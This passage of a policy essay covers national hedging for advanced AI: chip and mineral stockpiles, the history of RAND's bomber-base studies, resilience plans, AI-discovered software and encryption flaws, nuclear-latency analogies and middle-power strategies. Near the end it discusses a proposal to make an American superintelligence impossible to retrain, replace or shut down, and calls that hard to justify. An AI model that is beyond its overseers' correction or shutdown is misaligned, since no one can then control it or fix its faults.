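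But the reserve has to be in a form that factories can use. A carmaker that needs finished magnets can't do much with rare-earth ore, and most of the plants that refine it are in China. Spare parts, such as pumps for lithography machines, can be used immediately but may fit only one model. Officials therefore need to ask manufacturers which missing item would stop production first. For a data centre, that might be a large electrical transformer, which can take two years or more to arrive.

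Japan has combined reserves with a longer effort to depend less on Chinese rare earths. In 2010 Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped during a dispute over islands. Japan already held stocks of some rare metals, and it then helped finance an Australian producer and reduced how much rare earth its factories used. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade. Japan would still suffer if China cut it off, but it could hold out longer and buy from another supplier.

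### Whether stocks calm a rivalry

A reserve can make a crisis less dangerous by giving a government time. Without magnets, an American president might have had to choose within weeks between conceding to Beijing and retaliating. With a year's supply, the president could have negotiated or waited for a new factory to open. A reserve also makes an embargo less tempting, because the country imposing it loses sales immediately while its target is hardly affected. Jervis's argument about Britain and the sea applies here on a smaller scale.

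But the time a stockpile buys runs out. In the summer of 1941 the United States, Britain and the Netherlands cut off Japan's oil. Japan had stored enough for perhaps two years, and its naval leaders argued that they had to fight soon, while they still had fuel. The reserve had let Japan refuse American demands, but once the embargo began, the reserve also set a deadline for war. Huawei's stock of processors was limited too, though the company could use the time to develop a replacement. A reserve is safest when its owner has a realistic plan for what to do before it runs out.

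Reserves can also weaken sanctions as a deterrent. The United States and its allies might hope that China would hesitate to attack Taiwan for fear of losing foreign memory, machine parts and oil, but stockpiles of these would reduce that fear. In the earlier worked example, a stockpile that only cut state A's losses from war from 0.4 to 0.1 a year would make A attack. If the stockpile also raised A's chance of winning next year from 0.2 to 0.4, A would still wait. So a reserve can be stabilising if it makes a state more secure in peacetime, but it is dangerous if it only reduces the state's losses in war.

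For the same reason, a rival may see a growing stockpile as preparation for war. Western analysts watch China's purchases of oil and grain partly for signs that it expects a blockade, but these purchases are ambiguous because governments also buy when prices are low. Secrecy makes the problem worse. The United States publishes the level of its petroleum reserve every week, while China treats much of the information about its reserves as secret. With published figures, a rival can see whether a stock is enough for a few months of ordinary production or for years of war.

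The most common problem with stockpiling may be that it creates shortages for other countries. When Chinese companies hoard memory or American agencies buy scarce chips, prices rise and other buyers rush to place orders. Carroll worries about this effect on American companies, but it would be worse for smaller countries, which have less money and less influence with suppliers. Mineral markets can be even more sensitive to stockpiling because they are small. A government can limit the damage by buying gradually, and allies can agree to share what they have instead of bidding against each other.

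### How the different stocks do on the four tests

These reserves protect only against shortages, so the table is limited to fears of an embargo, a blockade or a sudden need for more computing power.

| Reserve | Does it help if the fear is true? | What does it cost if the fear is false? | Can the rival see that it is defensive? | Does it give anyone a reason to act sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
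| Chips in storage | Yes, but for a short time | A lot, since idle chips quickly lose value | Only if there are too few to train a leading model | Its owner may want to use the chips before they age |
| Commercial capacity on call | Yes, if contracts and security work in a crisis | Little, since others use the machines meanwhile | Partly, since it looks like ordinary commercial growth | Little, though the data centres could become targets |
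| Minerals and spare parts | Yes, if they are in a usable form | Little for minerals, more for parts that become obsolete | Usually, if the amounts are public and modest | Little until an embargo starts the countdown |

Stockpiles of minerals and essential spare parts are the easiest to justify, and a government could reasonably buy several months' supply on suspicion alone. Arranging to use commercial computing power in an emergency is also easy to justify in countries with large data centres of their own. The hard part is getting companies and security officials to agree on the rules beforehand, and the American pilot suggests that few people treat this work as urgent when there is no crisis.

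Storing chips is much harder to justify. A small reserve makes sense as replacements for hospitals, armed forces and other users that can't wait for a delivery. Beyond that, a state would do better to use the chips than to store them. A reserve large enough to train a leading model would also alarm a rival, though without new purchases it would be too small to train one after a year or two. If the government kept adding new chips, the rival would see a growing cluster of the newest chips under state control, which is also what the start of a national project to build superintelligence would look like.

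## Preparing to withstand a rival's breakthrough

Besides stockpiles, a state needs defences that still work after a rival has pulled ahead in AI. The United States faced a similar problem in the early 1950s. Its nuclear bombers were better than the Soviet Union's, but a surprise attack could have destroyed most of them on their bases.

### Bombers on open runways

In 1951 a RAND team that included the mathematician Albert Wohlstetter began studying where the US Air Force should base its bombers. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared possible sites by their distance from targets and supplies, and by how easily the Soviet Union could attack them. Overseas bases were the most exposed to attack.

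The researchers then studied bases inside the United States more closely. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) concluded that a well-planned surprise attack could prevent any large retaliation. The bombers sat unsheltered at a few bases, the radar network had large gaps, and crews reacted too slowly to get away. Even high-level war games had not revealed the danger, partly because their designers assumed that Soviet aircraft would fly into the strongest American defences instead of around them.

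Buying more bombers would not have solved the problem, because one bomb from an obsolete plane could destroy many modern bombers. A large unprotected force even gave the Soviet Union a reason to attack, since the Soviets could win a war by striking first, but not otherwise. Shelters would remove that reason. RAND calculated that 250 Soviet missiles could destroy 80% of an unsheltered force, but that the same result would take 16,800 missiles if the bombers were in strong concrete shelters. Each B-52's shelter would cost about $1.6 million.

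RAND recommended about fifty measures, which together would cost roughly 5% of planned spending on the bomber force and its defence. It proposed committing less than $60 million immediately to start the research, testing and diplomacy that would take longest.

Over the following decade the Air Force kept part of its bomber force on alert, spread it across more bases and put missiles in underground silos. The Navy, for its own reasons, began sending missile submarines to sea in 1960. The Soviet Union later protected its forces in similar ways. Neither side could then hope to escape retaliation by striking first, so a leader who received an alarming report had time to find out whether it was true. In 1956 RAND had accepted that the Soviet Union could protect its forces too, but still considered protection the most important source of stability.

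Soviet missiles arrived much more slowly than American analysts had feared, so some of this protection came earlier than it had to. Protecting early did little harm compared with the missile build-up that the same fear produced. But some protective measures were themselves dangerous. American bombers flying on alert with hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, scattering plutonium both times.

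### Two plans for the years before AGI

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) model their strategy on nuclear planning, where "rideout" meant surviving an attack before deciding how to answer it. They apply the word to an AI transition that might last years. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop answers to a rival's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons appear. They don't propose trying to win the AI race or slow it down.

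RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026) compares the country to a boat running unmapped rapids. The crew can steer a little but can't stop the river, so its first job is to keep the boat upright. Frelinger, a former nuclear analyst and one of the two speakers, says this approach treats time as an asset. A government that can survive a mistake doesn't have to treat every decision as a matter of life and death.

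Michael Mazarr, also at RAND, published a similar plan in February 2026 as an alternative to MAIM, whose threats he considers neither credible nor stabilising. Mazarr calls it Resilient Equilibrium, and it has four elements:

- **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would work together on dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
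- **Intelligence.** Each government would track which AI abilities were advancing fastest and prepare to identify who was behind an attack.
- **Continued investment.** The United States would stay close enough to the front that no rival's lead made it desperate.
- **Broad resilience.** The government would hide, disperse, harden and duplicate parts of the AI industry, and prepare utilities and the public to carry on through disruption.

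Mazarr considers resilience the most important preparation. He also wants the United States to keep many different ways to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to get away with an attack that superintelligence made possible.

The two plans share much of the same practical work, but Mazarr's promises need Beijing's cooperation, and he accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to be enough. A government could carry out the main Rideout measures by itself. Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, and he expects many of the first serious dangers to come from criminals, terrorists or malfunctioning AI. Frelinger and Mueller are more ambitious and intend their strategy to be useful whatever course AI takes.

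Resilience could also help a country that comes second do better economically. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that success depends on the benefit left after accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose AI is worth 100 a year to each of two countries. The first loses 60 a year to such incidents, while the second starts two years later but loses only 30. The first gains 40 a year and the second 70, so the second's total gain overtakes the first's during the fifth year. This assumes that the first country doesn't use its two-year lead to shut the other out.

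### What defenders gained from Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was strikingly good at hacking software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their own systems, rather than selling it widely. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, though it was less clear how much better Mythos was at finding them in practice.

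On 9 June Anthropic began selling Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Access to Mythos itself was still limited to vetted organisations, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Defenders therefore had about two months before the public could buy a comparable model, and somewhat longer before Z.ai said it had matched Mythos.

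The value of two months depends on how fast people can repair software. If a model found 1,000 serious flaws on the first day and engineers could repair five a day, 700 would remain after 60 days. At 15 a day, 100 would remain. Users then have to install the repairs, which hospitals and factories often do slowly. Meanwhile, an attacker can study a published repair to learn where the flaw was. To use such a head start well, a government should pay for maintenance and practise updating essential systems before the next model arrives.

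Early access did not end the danger. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that AI was uncovering old weaknesses in organisations that had bought cheap technology. LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'* quotes the prime minister, Andy Burnham, as saying that Britain suffered more cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months. This comparison doesn't show how many of those attacks used AI, or how many more there would have been without the repairs.

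Defenders got this head start only because the company that built the model chose to share it with them. A Chinese or criminal group with the same ability might have told nobody. Access was also easy to lose, as users found when the American export directive took effect in June. And the programme looked less defensive from Beijing, because the same AI could find flaws in Chinese networks.

### Replacing encryption before a rival breaks it

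A state can protect its communications from a secret discovery if it has already stopped using the vulnerable system. Governments are now trying to replace vulnerable encryption before such a discovery is made.

Most secure internet connections begin with public-key encryption, which lets two strangers agree on a secret key while others listen. One common system, RSA, works because multiplying two huge prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is extremely hard. Gongora, in *Digital security*, explains that Peter Shor showed in 1994 how a powerful enough quantum computer could recover the primes. Nobody has built one that powerful, but an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and read them once someone does.

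Post-quantum cryptography replaces RSA and similar systems with mathematics that should resist quantum computers. FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks* describes the three American standards that NIST released in August 2024 after about eight years of work. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. The third, a backup for signatures, uses different mathematics.

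On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack on lattices, which an unreleased Claude model had found. It is faster than older methods on extremely large lattices but slower at the sizes people use. In ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, the IBM cryptographer Vadim Lyubashevsky says that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest version of either standard. He is one of 21 cryptographers who reviewed the results. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the group expects the attack to improve soon, and Anthropic has less long-term confidence in the kind of lattice that both standards use.

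Other discoveries about the older encryption are still secret. On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting systems in use, but saw no immediate or widespread threat. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that nine technology companies endorsed a faster move to post-quantum encryption the same day. NIST then promised to retire the old systems sooner, without giving new dates. In CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, described a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use but gave no details. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said AI companies had briefed him, advised people to assume that the threat covered RSA and elliptic curves, another common system. It is unconfirmed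 whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

In The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the reviewers favour adopting lattices quickly, even though an AI has just found a weakness in them, because waiting would leave organisations with older systems that a far smaller quantum computer could break. They also advise against relying on lattices alone. A hybrid connection uses two schemes together, so an attacker has to break both. If each had an independent 5% chance of failing within ten years, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. But the risks may not be independent, since an AI that breaks one scheme might be good at breaking others. Many current hybrids also pair ML-KEM with elliptic curves, so they would lose much of their extra protection if Prince's advice proved correct. The reviewers therefore want NIST to approve more schemes based on different mathematics.

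Replacing RSA with new encryption protects a ministry whether the next attack on RSA comes from a Chinese laboratory, a criminal gang or an American company. The ministry doesn't have to detect the discovery, work out who made it or respond in time. If someone breaks the new encryption instead, a ministry that designed its systems to let engineers swap algorithms will recover much faster than one that has to rebuild them.

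Changing encryption can't protect messages that a rival has already copied. Suppose a foreign ministry finishes migrating at the end of 2030 and its cables must stay secret for 25 years, so the last ones sent under the old encryption must stay secret until the end of 2055. If a rival breaks that encryption in 2040, it can read every cable it copied before the migration finished, and those from 2016 onwards will still need to be secret. This is a good reason to start with the most sensitive communications, even if the threat seems distant.

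According to the American timetable in MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, federal agencies must change how their most important systems agree on keys by the end of 2030 and how they sign data by the end of 2031. They have until 2035 for the rest. Britain's main deadlines are also 2031 and 2035. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, but Whitehouse expects the internal networks of large organisations to take much more work. He compares the job to preparing the world's computers for the year 2000. Gongora finds that organisations accept the need to change but then ask whether it could wait a few more years.

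### If attacks improve faster than defences

The main objection to all these preparations is that a rival's AI might improve faster than anyone could rebuild a defence against it. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous critique of Rideout, argues that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, might improve itself. If so, riding out the transition could merely delay defeat.

Suppose a country needs a year to rebuild its network defences. If attackers get a much better tool every two years, its defences will be up to date half the time. If they get one every two months, the new defences will be six generations behind when engineers finish them.

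Defences have become obsolete before. RAND's *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, written in 1954, found that a modest number of Soviet intercontinental missiles would defeat both the Air Force's planned defences and the extra ones RAND had recommended. Better radar might give only three minutes' warning. The shelters that RAND then proposed would work only because early missiles were so inaccurate. RAND assumed that half of them would miss by more than five nautical miles. As accuracy improved, submarines became more important. The United States kept a protected force through these changes, but it had years to adapt.

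Mazarr answers that AI will advance gradually and unevenly, and that turning discoveries into working weapons will take years. He is probably right about factories and armies, but he rejects the objection's premise instead of showing that resilience would work if the premise were true.

Some defences don't have to improve as fast as the attacker does. A valve that a worker turns by hand is safe from hackers, however clever they are. A computer a thousand times faster is little help in guessing a 256-bit encryption key, because the extra speed offsets only about ten of the 256 bits. A mathematical shortcut could break the encryption, but it would not affect the valve. Submarines also remain useful unless the rival can find nearly all of them at once. Officials who fear very fast progress should therefore prefer defences that rely on physical separation, large safety margins and several independent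 methods to those that need constant updating.

The defender would have AI too. A country seven months behind today's leader can still use AI to find its own flaws, though this helps less if the leader's research suddenly speeds up. Resilience also can't stop a rival's economy from growing a hundred times larger. A nuclear-armed state with protected forces could probably still refuse the worst demands. A state without such forces might gain only a few months, which would be valuable if it could use the time to find an ally, copy the technology or negotiate.

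### The tests applied to defences

| Defence | Does it help if the fear is true? | What does it cost if the fear is false? | Can the rival see that it is defensive? | Does it give anyone a reason to act sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected nuclear forces | Yes, for a nuclear-armed state | A lot, though they also deter other threats | Usually, unless they could also disarm the rival | Little once they are in place, but forces on alert can have accidents |
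| Early access to new AI for defenders | Yes, if people make and install the repairs | Little, since the flaws are real | Only partly, since the same AI can find the rival's flaws | Attackers may use flaws before they disappear |
| Post-quantum encryption | Yes, for messages sent after the change | Some money and much staff time, but quantum computers are a threat anyway | Yes, since the standards are public and the rival can adopt them | Spies have reason to copy more data now |
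| Backup services and dispersed records | Yes, against disruption | Little, since they also help in floods and power cuts | Yes | Almost none |
| Hardened data centres for training AI | Yes, against sabotage | A lot, especially if hardening slows research | Hardly, since they also protect a race for superintelligence | The rival may attack before the work is finished |

A government can justify backups and post-quantum encryption on ordinary grounds, even if it doubts advanced AI is near. Early access for defenders is also worth arranging, but a government can't rely on it because it doesn't control who makes the next breakthrough. Only for the defence in the last row is there serious doubt about whether it would make a rivalry safer.

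### Protecting the data centres that train AI

Data centres are easy to find and hard to move, so any state that relies on them has good reason to protect them. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) puts the power demand of Anthropic and Amazon's site in Indiana at about 751 megawatts, and its computing capacity at the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors. On 1 March 2026, Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Customers across the region lost service.

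War on the Rocks' *Gathering Clouds* recommends spreading data and computing across many places so that services can move when one site fails. Its author works for Microsoft, which sells cloud services, and acknowledges the conflict of interest. But Ukraine's experience supports the recommendation. Just before Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine's parliament allowed the government to keep data in commercial clouds abroad. An early Russian missile hit a government data centre, but the government kept working from copies stored elsewhere in Europe.

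Dispersal works well for tax records, hospital systems and AI models already in use. Training a leading model is harder to disperse because it works best with huge numbers of closely connected chips, so protecting it mostly requires guards, air defences and stronger buildings.

The comparison with Wohlstetter's bombers is less reassuring here, because sheltering a bomber preserves its owner's ability to retaliate, but a sheltered training centre can go on making its owner stronger. If a government holds back from a race to superintelligence partly because it fears sabotage, protection removes that reason for restraint. The anonymous critic of Rideout warns that Beijing could see American hardening as preparation for a breakout. In the earlier worked example, state B attacked when A's hedge was about to make A dominant, and an unfinished shield over A's main AI project could also provoke an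 attack.

Leaving the project exposed is also dangerous, because its owner may hurry to finish before an enemy strikes, and a small state or terrorist group may attack for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. These dangers easily justify protection against drones, thieves and ordinary hackers, although Katzke and Futerman warn that a rival unable to steal the research has more reason to use force. Burying a national training centre deep enough to survive an attack by a great power is harder to justify. A government considering this should expect its rival to ask what the centre is for, and would need a convincing answer before construction began.

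## Keeping the ability to build or buy advanced AI later

Most countries have no leading AI project to protect, but they can keep the ability to build or buy advanced AI later, in case a rival's progress or a supplier's behaviour makes it necessary. Some governments have maintained a similar option for nuclear weapons since the 1950s, and political scientists have studied what they gained from it.

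### States that stopped short of the bomb

In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), Ariel Levite asked why dozens of countries that people in the 1960s expected to build nuclear weapons never did. He mainly credits the United States, which created a political climate that encouraged restraint. But some of these countries hadn't completely given up on building them. Levite describes nuclear hedging as a strategy between pursuing a bomb and abandoning the effort.

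Vipin Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) classifies nuclear hedgers by what holds them back, a scheme that Shaw (2022) sets out in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*. A technical hedger faces no urgent threat but may collect useful technology in case it ever wants a bomb. An insurance hedger is threatened but has a formal guarantee from a great power, and it prepares in case that guarantee fails. A hard hedger is threatened and has no guarantee, but its politicians can't agree on whether to build a bomb. If they agree to build one, it stops hedging. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* gives Brazil as an example of a technical hedger, Japan as an insurance hedger and Sweden as a hard hedger.

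Sweden planned its civilian nuclear industry with a bomb in mind. According to *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Physics Today), the country's defence researchers and a government-controlled company agreed in 1949 on reactors and a reprocessing plant that could supply weapons-grade plutonium if parliament ever wanted it. *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter, 2010) found that by 1968 Sweden could have produced weapons within a few years. Sweden gave up the option because the public increasingly opposed it, Washington discouraged it, norms against new nuclear powers were strengthening, and keeping it open conflicted with the civilian industry's goals. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) reports that Sweden's exploration of the bomb also won it American help with nuclear power and an unspoken promise of protection.

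Japan has far more plutonium than Sweden ever had. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), from Japan's Cabinet Office, puts the country's stock at 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, with 9.9 tonnes in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb. By that measure, the stock in Japan would be enough for more than 1,200 bombs, although over a fifth of it is already in finished reactor fuel. Levite and Dalton think Japan could probably build a weapon within months, but they see little public evidence that it has active plans to. Japan publishes its holdings to the kilogram, and in June 2026 the IAEA again found no sign that it had diverted any.

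Iran moved closer to a bomb and gave others less reason to trust it. It enriched uranium to 60%, well short of the roughly 90% that weapons designers prefer but far beyond what its power reactors needed. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms of this material in June 2025, enough for ten bombs if enriched further, at about 42 kilograms per bomb.

Analysts often measure a country's progress toward a nuclear weapon by its breakout time, or how long it would take to make enough material for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal lengthened Iran's from two or three months to about a year. In July 2024 the US secretary of state put it at one or two weeks. Building a weapon that a missile could carry would have taken much longer, but the short breakout time alarmed Iran's enemies. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025.

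### Whether latency protects anyone

The most direct benefit of latency is in bargaining. A state that wants a concession in return for not building a bomb has to convince others that it could build one and that it will stop if it gets the concession. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) argues that this works best with a moderate amount of latency. If a state has too little, others don't believe its threat, and if it has too much, they don't trust its promise because it could finish a bomb soon after getting the concession. West Germany made both its threat and its promise believable. According to *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta 2019), its ability to build nuclear weapons helped it win better terms from Washington during the Cold War for agreeing not to build them.

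It is less clear that latency deters attacks. Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, compared states with and without enrichment or reprocessing plants on a range of military and bargaining outcomes and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence".

Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, is more optimistic, but only about states that aren't rushing to build a bomb. He and his assistants identified about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries. He then examined how voting at the United Nations changed between pairs of rivals from 1946 to 2010 after one of them became able to make bomb material. UN voting is a common measure of how similar two countries' foreign policies are. If the state showed restraint, the rivals' positions became 8% to 12% more similar over at least the next six years. If it was racing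 for a bomb, they became 10% to 32% less similar. States that showed restraint also had fewer international crises, while those that raced faced a significant risk of preventive attack.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Mehta and Whitlark's conclusion is about latent states in general, while Fuhrmann separates the patient ones from the hurried ones. His result could partly reflect reverse causation, because a state whose relations with a rival are already improving has less need to race. His statistical methods reduce this problem but can't remove it. UN votes are also weak evidence about decisions to go to war. Japan hasn't been attacked, but it also has an American alliance, so its plutonium may have contributed little to its safety.

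The evidence is stronger on what makes latency dangerous. Fuhrmann argues that a state must persuade others that it is content to remain without a bomb, which is easier if its plants are inspected and have a believable civilian use. Its intentions also become harder to judge as it gets closer to being able to build one. Levite and Dalton add that a programme can keep advancing because scientists push for the next step and politicians start to expect a weapon.

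### What a country would have to keep ready

An AI equivalent of latency needs several ingredients, and a country that lacks one may not be able to use the others. The least familiar ingredient is model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without its developer's permission.

| Ingredient | How a state can keep it ready | What can go wrong |
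|---|---|---|
| Trained staff | Pay engineers to train and adapt smaller models | They leave for better-paid jobs abroad |
| Data centres | Let businesses use them, with a right to take them over in an emergency | They are too small or too scattered for a large training run |
| Power | Reserve sites and grid connections early | A missing transformer delays the project by two years |
| Chips | Sign long-term orders with more than one supplier | The exporting government refuses a licence |
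| Model weights | Save copies of freely downloadable models | The saved models fall behind |

Model weights are by far the cheapest item to store. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Staff are probably the hardest to keep, because people who have only read about large training runs will make expensive mistakes on their first one. Nuclear programmes have the same weakness. Levite and Dalton note that bomb material keeps well, while facilities and expertise decay unless a state pays to maintain them.

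A country also has to decide what it wants to be able to do with AI. Running a good model during an embargo takes saved weights, some chips and a competent operations team. Adapting that model for the tax office or the army takes better engineers and suitable data. Training a leading model from scratch takes everything in the table, on a scale that only American and Chinese developers have reached. All three are often called "sovereign AI", so a government that has only bought a data centre can announce that it has achieved sovereignty.

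### Where the comparison with the bomb fails

Nuclear inspectors can check a state's plutonium against a threshold. By the IAEA's measure, 5 kilograms is too little for a bomb and 10 is enough. Nobody knows how many chips or engineers would be enough for AGI, so no government can say how close it is, and its rivals can't check. States therefore have no basis for agreeing on a limit. Volpe's sweet spot is also hard to find, since a state can't tell when its capacity has begun to look like a dash for superintelligence.

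AI also keeps advancing, so a country's data centres age in the same way as stored chips. Better training methods bring them closer to being able to produce today's best model, but they fall further behind the leaders as leading training runs grow. By contrast, a country that could build a 1945-style bomb in 1970 could still build one today, and it would still destroy a city.

The better methods let a country do more each year without foreign help, which helps if it fears an embargo but helps little if it fears domination by whoever has the best AI. Nuclear hedgers never had to separate these fears, because even a crude bomb would do much of what they wanted.

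Latency is a weaker deterrent in AI than in nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann describes three ways nuclear latency can deter an opponent. A state can threaten to build a bomb if provoked, threaten to build one and use it, or be so close to having one that the opponent can't be sure it doesn't already. A threat to build advanced AI in two years would not deter a rival that already had it and was improving it quickly. Doubt about what a state already has might deter better, since nobody outside a company knows exactly what its unreleased models can do, but few middle powers could plausibly be hiding a leading model.

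The comparison also fails in a more encouraging way, because AI equipment earns money. A reprocessing plant rarely pays for itself, while a country can rent out a data centre from the day it opens, so the hedge may cost little if the fear proves false. Ordinary commercial use also makes the equipment less alarming, but it means outsiders learn less from seeing it. Enriching uranium to 60% was a warning sign because Iran had no good civilian reason to do it. AI has no obvious equivalent until a government gathers most of its chips into one project.

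### Four strategies for middle powers

A middle power has to worry both about a hostile state with better AI and about a friendly state that might withdraw access to its AI, as the United States briefly did in June 2026. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four strategies for countries in this position.

States can specialise in something the leaders in AI need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, which gives the Netherlands something to bargain with. Chatham House advises governments to concentrate on one or two such areas and to block foreign takeovers of important companies. It regards Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014, for over $500 million, as a major strategic loss for Britain.

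States can align with one superpower in return for good terms. The United Arab Emirates offered money, energy and a useful location, and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme of giant data centres. A junior partner gets the best technology quickly but has little recourse if the superpower's priorities change. Chatham House calls alignment a bet rather than a hedge, and suggests agreeing in writing beforehand when either side may suspend the deal.

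States can share costs and bargain together, as the European Union does with its supercomputers and AI rules. This makes members harder to isolate, but they have to trust each other. Most EU countries also still depend on American cloud companies.

Finally, states can hedge in the diplomatic sense by combining suppliers. Japan uses Nvidia's chips and American cloud services, works with the Japanese company SoftBank, and pays for Japanese-language models for government use. A country that does this needs skilled staff to make the systems work together and keep every supplier replaceable. Chatham House also recommends setting money aside and negotiating with substitute suppliers before supplies are cut off. But mixing American, Chinese and European technology, especially in defence, can make the United States, China and Europe all suspicious.

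Most governments are mixing these strategies, and their budgets are large for them but small beside those of the leaders. South Korea's 2026 budget has about 10 trillion won (roughly $7 billion) for AI, which is three times the 2025 figure but about 1% of what five American companies expect to invest in the same year. Japan's industry ministry has about ¥1.2 trillion ($8 billion) for advanced chips and AI in the year from April 2026, including ¥387 billion for domestic models, data and AI for robots. Canada's latest budget promised C$926 million over five years for public AI computing, and Britain's Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million.

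A country can pay for a domestic model and still depend on a foreign developer for part of it. South Korea is running a competition to develop a national model, and it wants the winners to reach at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. In January 2026 it dropped the entry from the internet company Naver, which had reused trained components from Alibaba's Qwen models.

### Securing access instead of building

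Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, agrees that middle powers need the best AI but thinks they should import it. He argues that small differences in quality could matter a great deal, because companies with weaker AI could lose to foreign competitors and a country with weaker AI than its attackers would be harder to defend. He opposes building it because middle powers lack the capital, energy, chips and talent, and their most ambitious plans would only match the computing capacity America had a year earlier.

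Leicht thinks it is especially dangerous for a government to believe that its national champion is about to catch up. A shock might force a government that had ignored AI altogether to change course, but one that has spent a few hundred million on a domestic developer can keep believing that it is dealing with the problem. It may also make businesses use the domestic product, which leaves them less competitive.

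He proposes "compute for access" deals, in which a middle power hosts data centres for a leading developer and gets guaranteed use of its models. The contracts should cover three different risks:

- **The supplier raises prices or sells a worse version.** The country needs to be able to switch, so its software should work with several models.
- **The supplier runs short of computing power and serves others first.** Providers in several countries help, as do data centres at home.
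- **The supplier cuts the country off.** Secure domestic data centres should run the most sensitive systems, and allies could keep a developer such as France's Mistral as a shared fallback.

The US government's order of June 2026 is a hard case for this plan, because Anthropic had to obey it regardless of its contracts with customers. Leicht answers that American companies with valuable data centres abroad would lobby Washington to exempt the host countries. That might shorten a cut-off, but a hospital would still need something to run in the meantime. Leicht also co-wrote a report for an American think tank on how Washington could promote AI exports to its allies, so his advice to buyers fits well with his advice to Washington.

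He is sceptical of relying on open models because they are usually a generation behind and their developers could stop releasing them. That is a good reason not to plan on future releases, but it doesn't apply to models a country has already downloaded and tested, which no foreign government can switch off.

Leicht also estimates that a group of allied democracies could gain real independence by building a leading model for about $500 billion over four years, using some three million advanced chips. He expects each six months of delay to add about $100 billion. Rich countries could together afford the roughly $125 billion a year, but the chips would have to come from American companies, so Washington could stop the project by refusing to export them. Leicht doubts the project will happen, though he accepts that nothing else would fully protect a country if having the best AI proves decisive.

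### Keeping leverage over the United States

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes a two-stage plan based on a more extreme forecast, in which American companies build superintelligence and the United States might produce 99% of the world's output. A contract would then be worth little, because nobody could enforce it.

In the first stage, middle powers keep as much economic and military strength as they can while AI improves rapidly. They host data centres, buy stakes in AI companies and build the factories and robots that advanced AI will need. They also bargain with the United States, which wants their help against China. If it denied them its best AI, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking machines to China. Late in the process, they might demand a way to disable American data centres in case the United States breaks its promises.

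In the second stage, they use that strength to ensure that American superintelligence will refuse to attack or dominate other countries. The United States could still become far richer than everyone else.

The first stage has a lot in common with Leicht's proposal, and most of it would be useful even if superintelligence never came. The threat to switch to China, however, has the problem that Volpe found in nuclear bargaining. To make the threat believable, a country would have to build real ties with Chinese AI companies, and those ties would make Washington doubt that the country would stay loyal once it got what it wanted. The United States would also have a strong reason to replace Dutch and Japanese suppliers before they could carry out the threat.

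The second stage is even harder, as Forethought accepts. To bind itself reliably, the United States would have to be unable to retrain the AI, replace it or destroy the data centres it ran on. That would mean permanently giving an AI system part of the government's power, which Americans might reasonably think insane. Other countries would find the arrangement very hard to verify, and they would have less to bargain with the longer they waited to ask for it.

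### Whether many hedgers steady the balance

Forethought lists arguments for and against several countries remaining powerful. A political collapse in the United States would not become a collapse everywhere, and the other countries could press both leaders to slow down. But more independent powers could also mean more wars, fiercer competition and more governments able to misuse technologies that favour attackers. Whitlark and Mehta similarly worry that nuclear latency could set off arms races as it spreads, particularly in regions that are already violent.

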